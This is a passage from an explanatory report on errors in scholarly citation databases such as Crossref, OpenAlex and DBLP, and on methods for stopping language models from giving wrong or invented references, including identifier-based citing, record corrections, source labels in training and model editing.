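In the design Tay describes, the model cites only by identifier and an ordinary program fills in the details, which prevents invented references. For the barley paper, the model might write "barley yields recovered within two seasons" and add only the identifier B-2019-07. The program prints the stored details only if the search returned B-2019-07, so a made-up identifier never reaches the reader.

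Szeider (2026) tested a version of this with DBLP in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*. He took 104 papers and described each as vaguely as a busy author might, for example as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to produce the full reference. It could use web search alone, search DBLP and write the entry itself, or search DBLP and pass only the record's key to a program that fetched the entry and saved it to a file. The table gives averages over three runs.

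| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes the entry | DBLP, program fetches the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Details or authors missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| False details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

With web search alone, the model's false details were plausible. It changed the unfamiliar name "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad" and made up page numbers it couldn't find. When it wrote entries from DBLP's records, it falsified nothing but left out many details. Bypassing the model removed these omissions.

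Rao and Callison-Burch describe this method as requiring the user to identify the right database entry by hand. In Szeider's test the model chose the entry itself, which is why about one reference in six accurately described the wrong paper. Such an error may be harder to notice than an invented reference, because all its details match a real paper. Szeider expects fewer of these errors if the model asks the user which paper they mean.

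The zeros in the last column mean that the entries were identical to DBLP's, since DBLP was also the answer key. If DBLP had a wrong year, the program would print it every time and the test would count it as correct. Citing by identifier thus turns an occasional error into a consistent one, but correcting the record would correct every later answer. No such correction exists for a detail that a model makes up.

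A valid identifier also doesn't mean that the paper supports the sentence before it. A model could write that barley never recovers from flooding and add B-2019-07, and the program would print a correct reference to a paper that found the opposite. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined systems that write long reports with several cooperating models. In one of them, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the main model, which coordinates the others, and most of these were citation errors. Checking whether a source supports a claim requires reading the source, and Tay notes that none of the methods for automating this is foolproof.

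Even a good method of that kind would fail if an abstract were misplaced. If the barley record contains the abstract of a study on wheat, the model can summarise it accurately and attach the right identifier. A checker that compares the sentence with the stored abstract will find that they agree, and the program will credit Oppdal and Feld with a finding about wheat.

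## Repairs to records, corpora and source labels, and what they achieved

Someone who notices that the barley record contains the abstract of a study on wheat can ask for a correction, which repairs one record. Others have corrected errors in bulk, cleaned the text that models train on, labelled that text with its sources, or changed facts stored in trained models. They have rarely measured whether models describe papers more accurately afterwards.

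### Corrections to records

A reader who finds an error in a Crossref record can report it to the publisher or to Crossref, whose staff pass it on. Publishers can update their records for free, and anyone can look up when a record last changed. Crossref asks every publisher to name a contact for these reports, but if the publisher doesn't respond, the error stays. Crossref doesn't say how many reports lead to a correction.

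Some errors are regular enough for a program to fix. OpenCitations, which publishes free citation data drawn from Crossref, leaves out any citation whose DOI doesn't exist. Cioffi, Coppini and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and correcting invalid citations due to DOI errors in Crossref data*, tried to rescue 1,223,295 of these citations. They worked in three steps:

1. They looked up every DOI again and found that 57,196 citations had become valid in the meantime.
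2. They applied 23 rules to the rest. The rules delete text that doesn't belong to the identifier, such as a web address in front of it, a full stop or "[DOI]" after it, or a doubled underscore in the middle.
3. They looked up each shortened DOI and kept it only if it existed.

The rules fixed 141,809 citations, or 11.6%, and about 84% remained broken. The main drawback is labour, since somebody has to read through the errors to write the rules, and rules written for one collection may not suit another.

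The team checked 193 of the repairs against the citing articles. They confirmed 191, could not open one article, and found one wrong repair. In that case, a preprint had cited a well-known article by van der Maaten and Hinton, which has no DOI, with a nonexistent DOI that ended in a full stop. Deleting the full stop produced a working DOI for an unrelated article. The same nonexistent DOI appears in 118 citations of van der Maaten and Hinton, nearly all from the preprint server bioRxiv, so the rule would make 118 dead links lead to the wrong article.

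The true accuracy may be lower than 191 out of 193, because the team checked at most ten repairs for each rule, however often the rule applied. The rule that deletes trailing punctuation was involved in about 115,000 repairs, and it apparently produced the one found to be wrong. With one failure in ten checks, that rule's error rate could be several percent.

Correcting the errors at their source would achieve more. One publisher, Ovid Technologies, deposited more than 370,000 of the invalid citations, over twice as many as the 23 rules repaired. Almost all of them were to its own publications. Cioffi and colleagues suggested adding their rules to the software behind OpenCitations' data and sending publishers the cleaned identifiers.

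If OpenAlex's software has matched an author's affiliation to the wrong institution, staff at a member institution can change the match in an online editor, according to OpenAlex's *Affiliations*. Other people can email OpenAlex. OpenAlex says it can't sustain moderating requests from every user, so institutions do much of the work. The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research publishes a log of proposed corrections with 54,501 entries. OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reports that OpenAlex applied about 165,000 corrections from the ministry's tool. It also reports that a single software repair restored 23.9 million missing affiliation strings, which linked about 20 million works to their institutions again.

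Correcting errors by hand makes most sense where they do serious harm. Funders now check whether applicants have links to organisations on government watch lists. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* describes how wrong matches can implicate the wrong people. The software had linked the Optical Sciences Center at the University of Arizona to a company called Optical Sciences. It had also linked a division of a Japanese engineering firm to a Chinese organisation on a US trade blacklist because both names contain "System Equipment".

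OpenAlex's staff identified 192 listed organisations in its data, screened the roughly 2.5 million affiliation strings linked to them, and removed 6,191 wrong matches, about 0.25% of the strings. Most wrong matches in OpenAlex remain. OpenAlex puts the precision of its software above 98% for most academic institutions. If 2% of its 150 million linked strings were wrong, the clean-up would have removed about one in 500 of the errors.

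Other services can freely copy a correction made in OpenAlex. OpenAlex contrasts this with corrections that stay inside a commercial index. But a service that takes the record from Crossref will still get the error until the publisher corrects it there too.

### A filter for faulty abstracts

There are too many faulty abstracts to report each one by email, so Kim, Holst and Ginis are releasing the instructions they gave Claude for *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues* for others to use as a filter. In their test on 1,000 records, the filter would remove 118 of the 128 faulty abstracts and 30 of the 872 sound ones. Of the 852 left, 10 would be faulty, so the share of faulty abstracts would fall from 12.8% to 1.2%, with 3.4% of the sound ones lost. The filter would probably do somewhat worse on records that Kim and colleagues hadn't studied.

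A filter can't supply the missing abstract, and it wouldn't detect the wheat abstract in the barley record. Filtering also requires running a large language model on every record, and around 160 million OpenAlex records have an abstract. Kim and colleagues invite others to extend and correct their labels. They did not train a model on filtered abstracts, so the effect of filtering on what a model says about papers is unknown.

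### Cleaner training text

Developers can keep some errors out of the training text by reading a paper's LaTeX source, transcribing PDFs with better software, filtering out garbled documents and removing duplicates. Lo and colleagues measured how accurately their software extracted titles and references, which indicates how clean the text is but not what a model learns from it. Langlais and colleagues trained two small models on Common Corpus, including its corrected scans, and these did about as well on general tests as other models of their size. Because the other models were trained on different collections, the comparison can't show how much the cleaning helped. It also didn't test knowledge of papers.

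The training experiments on invented people suggest that correcting one-off errors would have little effect on what a model says about papers. Better text extraction should help more with repeated errors. Software that read the old two-column pages correctly would not have produced "vegetative electron microscopy", though it would still extract the phrase from later papers that printed it. Removing duplicates could do harm, because a model needs many mentions of a paper to recall it.

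The Allen Institute could test this fairly easily, because it has prepared papers with both GROBID (for peS2o) and olmOCR (for Dolma 3). Researchers could run the same papers through both programs, train otherwise identical small models on the two outputs, and ask each model for the papers' authors, years and page numbers.

### Source labels in pretraining

A developer who can't correct the text can at least label it with its source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. They left the domains out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

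A model of 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests when its training text carried source labels, and 55.7% when it did not. Without labels, a model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so labelling cut the training text required by a third with almost no extra work. Leaving the labels out of the last 10% of training was essential, since a model trained with labels throughout scored only 50.3% when tested without them.

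None of the ten tests includes questions about papers. The closest is TruthfulQA, whose questions are meant to lead a model to repeat common misconceptions. Labels raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%, but training on 80 billion more tokens of unlabelled text instead raised it to 37.8%. The labels may therefore have helped the model learn more efficiently in general, rather than taught it which sources to trust. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once.

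Another of their results points the same way. When they replaced every domain with a random string, the average score was still 56.7%. The labels apparently help because they group pages together, whatever the names mean. A label for nature.com would group a correct reference with a misprinted one, and the model would have no more reason than before to prefer the correct one. (A label that marked individual records as checked might help, since small experiments have shown that models can learn to trust one label over another.)

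Labels can also do harm. In experiments on artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labelled training made models worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt. The gap closed as the prompt grew longer. This could matter for questions about papers, which are mostly short, but it is unclear whether the effect carries over to ordinary language.

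### Teaching a model to name its sources

Other researchers have used labels to make a model cite the document it learned from. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave each of 100,000 documents about invented people an identifier, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh", built from the surnames in the document. They continued pretraining a 1.1-billion-parameter model on these documents, then tuned it to answer questions about half of them and add the source's identifier. They tested it on questions about the other half.

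Placing the identifier once at the start or end of a document hardly worked. When it followed every sentence, the model named the right document for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. It also answered 88.8% of questions correctly, compared with 80.9% for a model trained without identifiers. But the repeated identifiers added about 80% more tokens and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

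The task is harder with real papers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, repeated the experiment on Wikipedia, web pages, arXiv papers and newly written documents, using titles as identifiers. Their best method, called active indexing, adds machine-written questions and answers that link each fact to its document's title in many wordings. The table gives the results for short questions about arXiv papers. All rows except the last are for a 7-billion-parameter model.

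| Training | Citations that name the right paper | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning only | 0.6% | 65.9 |
| Title at the end of each passage | 2.4% | 65.7 |
| Title after every fact | 2.5% | 62.4 |
| Active indexing | 32.6% | 66.6 |
| GPT-4.1, shown three examples | 0.0% | 93.0 |

This experiment did measure how accurately the model described a paper's findings, and that accuracy barely changed, although the model became much better at naming the paper. GPT-4.1's answers may look better than they are because GPT-4.1 also did the grading. However, its score of zero for citations is harsh, since the other models could choose only from a list of existing titles and GPT-4.1 had no such list.

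That list prevents ghost references, as citing by identifier does in a search tool. Two-thirds of the citations were still wrong, but each named a real document. The method also requires a lot of added text. Huang and colleagues added 2.75 billion tokens of machine-written text to 390 million tokens of documents, about seven times the original amount.

The method also depends on correct metadata. If a record gives the wrong title, as 7% did in Lo and colleagues' check, active indexing would reinforce the mistake by repeating it in many wordings.

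### Editing a fact in a finished model

Once training is over, developers can try to change a single fact by editing a few of the model's parameters. Suppose a model says that the barley article appeared in 2016. Most current methods look for the word and the layer where a change shifts the answer most. The word is usually the last one in the name of the subject, here "Flooding". If $W$ is the block of parameters to be changed, $k_1$ is the model's internal state at that word before the block, and $m_1$ is the state after the block that would produce "2019", the method looks for a change $\Delta$ that minimises

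$$\lVert (W+\Delta)k_1 - m_1 \rVert + \lambda \sum_{j} \lVert (W+\Delta)k_j - m_j \rVert$$

The sum covers a sample of unrelated facts that should stay the same, and $\lambda$ sets how much they count.

Such edits succeed on the usual test, where the question has the same form as the edit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tried other forms after using nine methods to edit general facts, such as changing an actress's mother tongue from French to English. On one dataset, the edited Llama 3 model completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and similar sentences with the new answer 96% to 98% of the time. But it also gave that answer 67% to 77% of the time when the sentence ended in "is not". A Qwen model edited with the popular method MEMIT completed sentences with the new answer 93% of the time, but was right only 37% of the time when asked whether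 the new statement was true or false.

Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that all nine methods collapse on negation in all four datasets. On one dataset, the Llama model gave the new answer to negated sentences only 4% to 8% of the time. Unedited models may also handle "not" badly. Still, a user who asks "Did the barley article appear in 2019?" could get a different answer from one who asks for the year.

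When the edit contained "not", as in "is not English", the Llama model still completed the plain sentence with "English" in 76% to 86% of cases on the first dataset. Correcting a ghost reference this way, by teaching a model that Williamson did not write "Education Governance and Datafication", might therefore strengthen the link between his name and the title. Unlearning, which tries to suppress a fact without replacing it, would suit ghost references better, since they have no correct version to substitute.

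Later fine-tuning can also undo edits. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited several open models and then tuned them on unrelated tasks, as companies routinely do when adapting a model. In one case, the success rate of 1,000 edits to Llama 2 fell from 93% to 50%. On average, tuning removed about 40% of the editing success in Llama 2 and GPT2-XL and 16% in GPT-J. The losses varied greatly, and one combination of editing method and tuning left GPT-J's editing success almost unchanged, at 99%. In *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), about 80% of facts from pretraining survived tuning, and edited facts survived less often.

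Editing doesn't scale well either. With MEMIT, the success rate in GPT2-XL fell from 80% for 100 edits to 63% for 10,000, even before any tuning. *KLOD* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models lost previous edits as new ones accumulated and became worse at reasoning and answering questions. A developer could perhaps correct the year of a few famous papers this way, but the indexes contain millions of errors. These experiments also used small, mostly old models and edited facts that were not about papers.

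### One correction, followed to the end

How much it helps to correct an index depends on which system a reader uses. Suppose that Crossref and OpenAlex both date the barley article 2016, and that the *Journal of Shore Agriculture* corrects its deposit to 2019. Suppose also that a model's training text contained OpenAlex's page for the article and the 50 later papers that cite it, two of which date it 2016. Three of these 51 mentions are wrong, so a model that matches the frequencies in its text will give 2016 in about 5.9% of its answers.

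| System | Wrong answers before the correction | Wrong answers after OpenAlex has updated its record | What would remove the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool that queries OpenAlex directly | 100% | 0% | Nothing more |
| Search tool with its own copy of OpenAlex | 100% | 100% | Downloading a new copy |
| Model already trained, without search | 5.9% | 5.9% | Editing the model |
| Next model, trained on newly collected text | – | 3.9% | Correcting the two citing papers |

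Because the search tools read only one record, they are wrong every time until the new record replaces the faulty one, after which they are always right. An old copy can remain in use for a long time. Han (2026), in *Questions on snapshot variance and ID drops*, compared two downloads of OpenAlex's records for the University of Arizona's publications from 2024. The November 2025 download had 7,951 works and the May 2026 download had 9,492, so a tool still using the older copy would lack about 1,500 works, as well as any corrections made since.

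The trained model is wrong far less often, but the correction doesn't affect it, because its parameters don't change after training. Liu and colleagues call retraining prohibitively expensive, and nobody would retrain a model to correct one year. Developers regularly train new models, however, and the next one would be trained on the corrected page if they collected the web again. Its error rate would still fall only to 2/51, or 3.9%, because correcting the index doesn't change the two citing papers.

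A ghost reference is harder to remove. If Google Scholar deleted its entry for "Education Governance and Datafication", people searching there would no longer find it, but the 43 citations would stay in the papers, where a chatbot can find them on the web and the next model can learn from them. To remove them, the publisher of each paper would have to correct it, and the copies that universities and readers have saved would have to be replaced.
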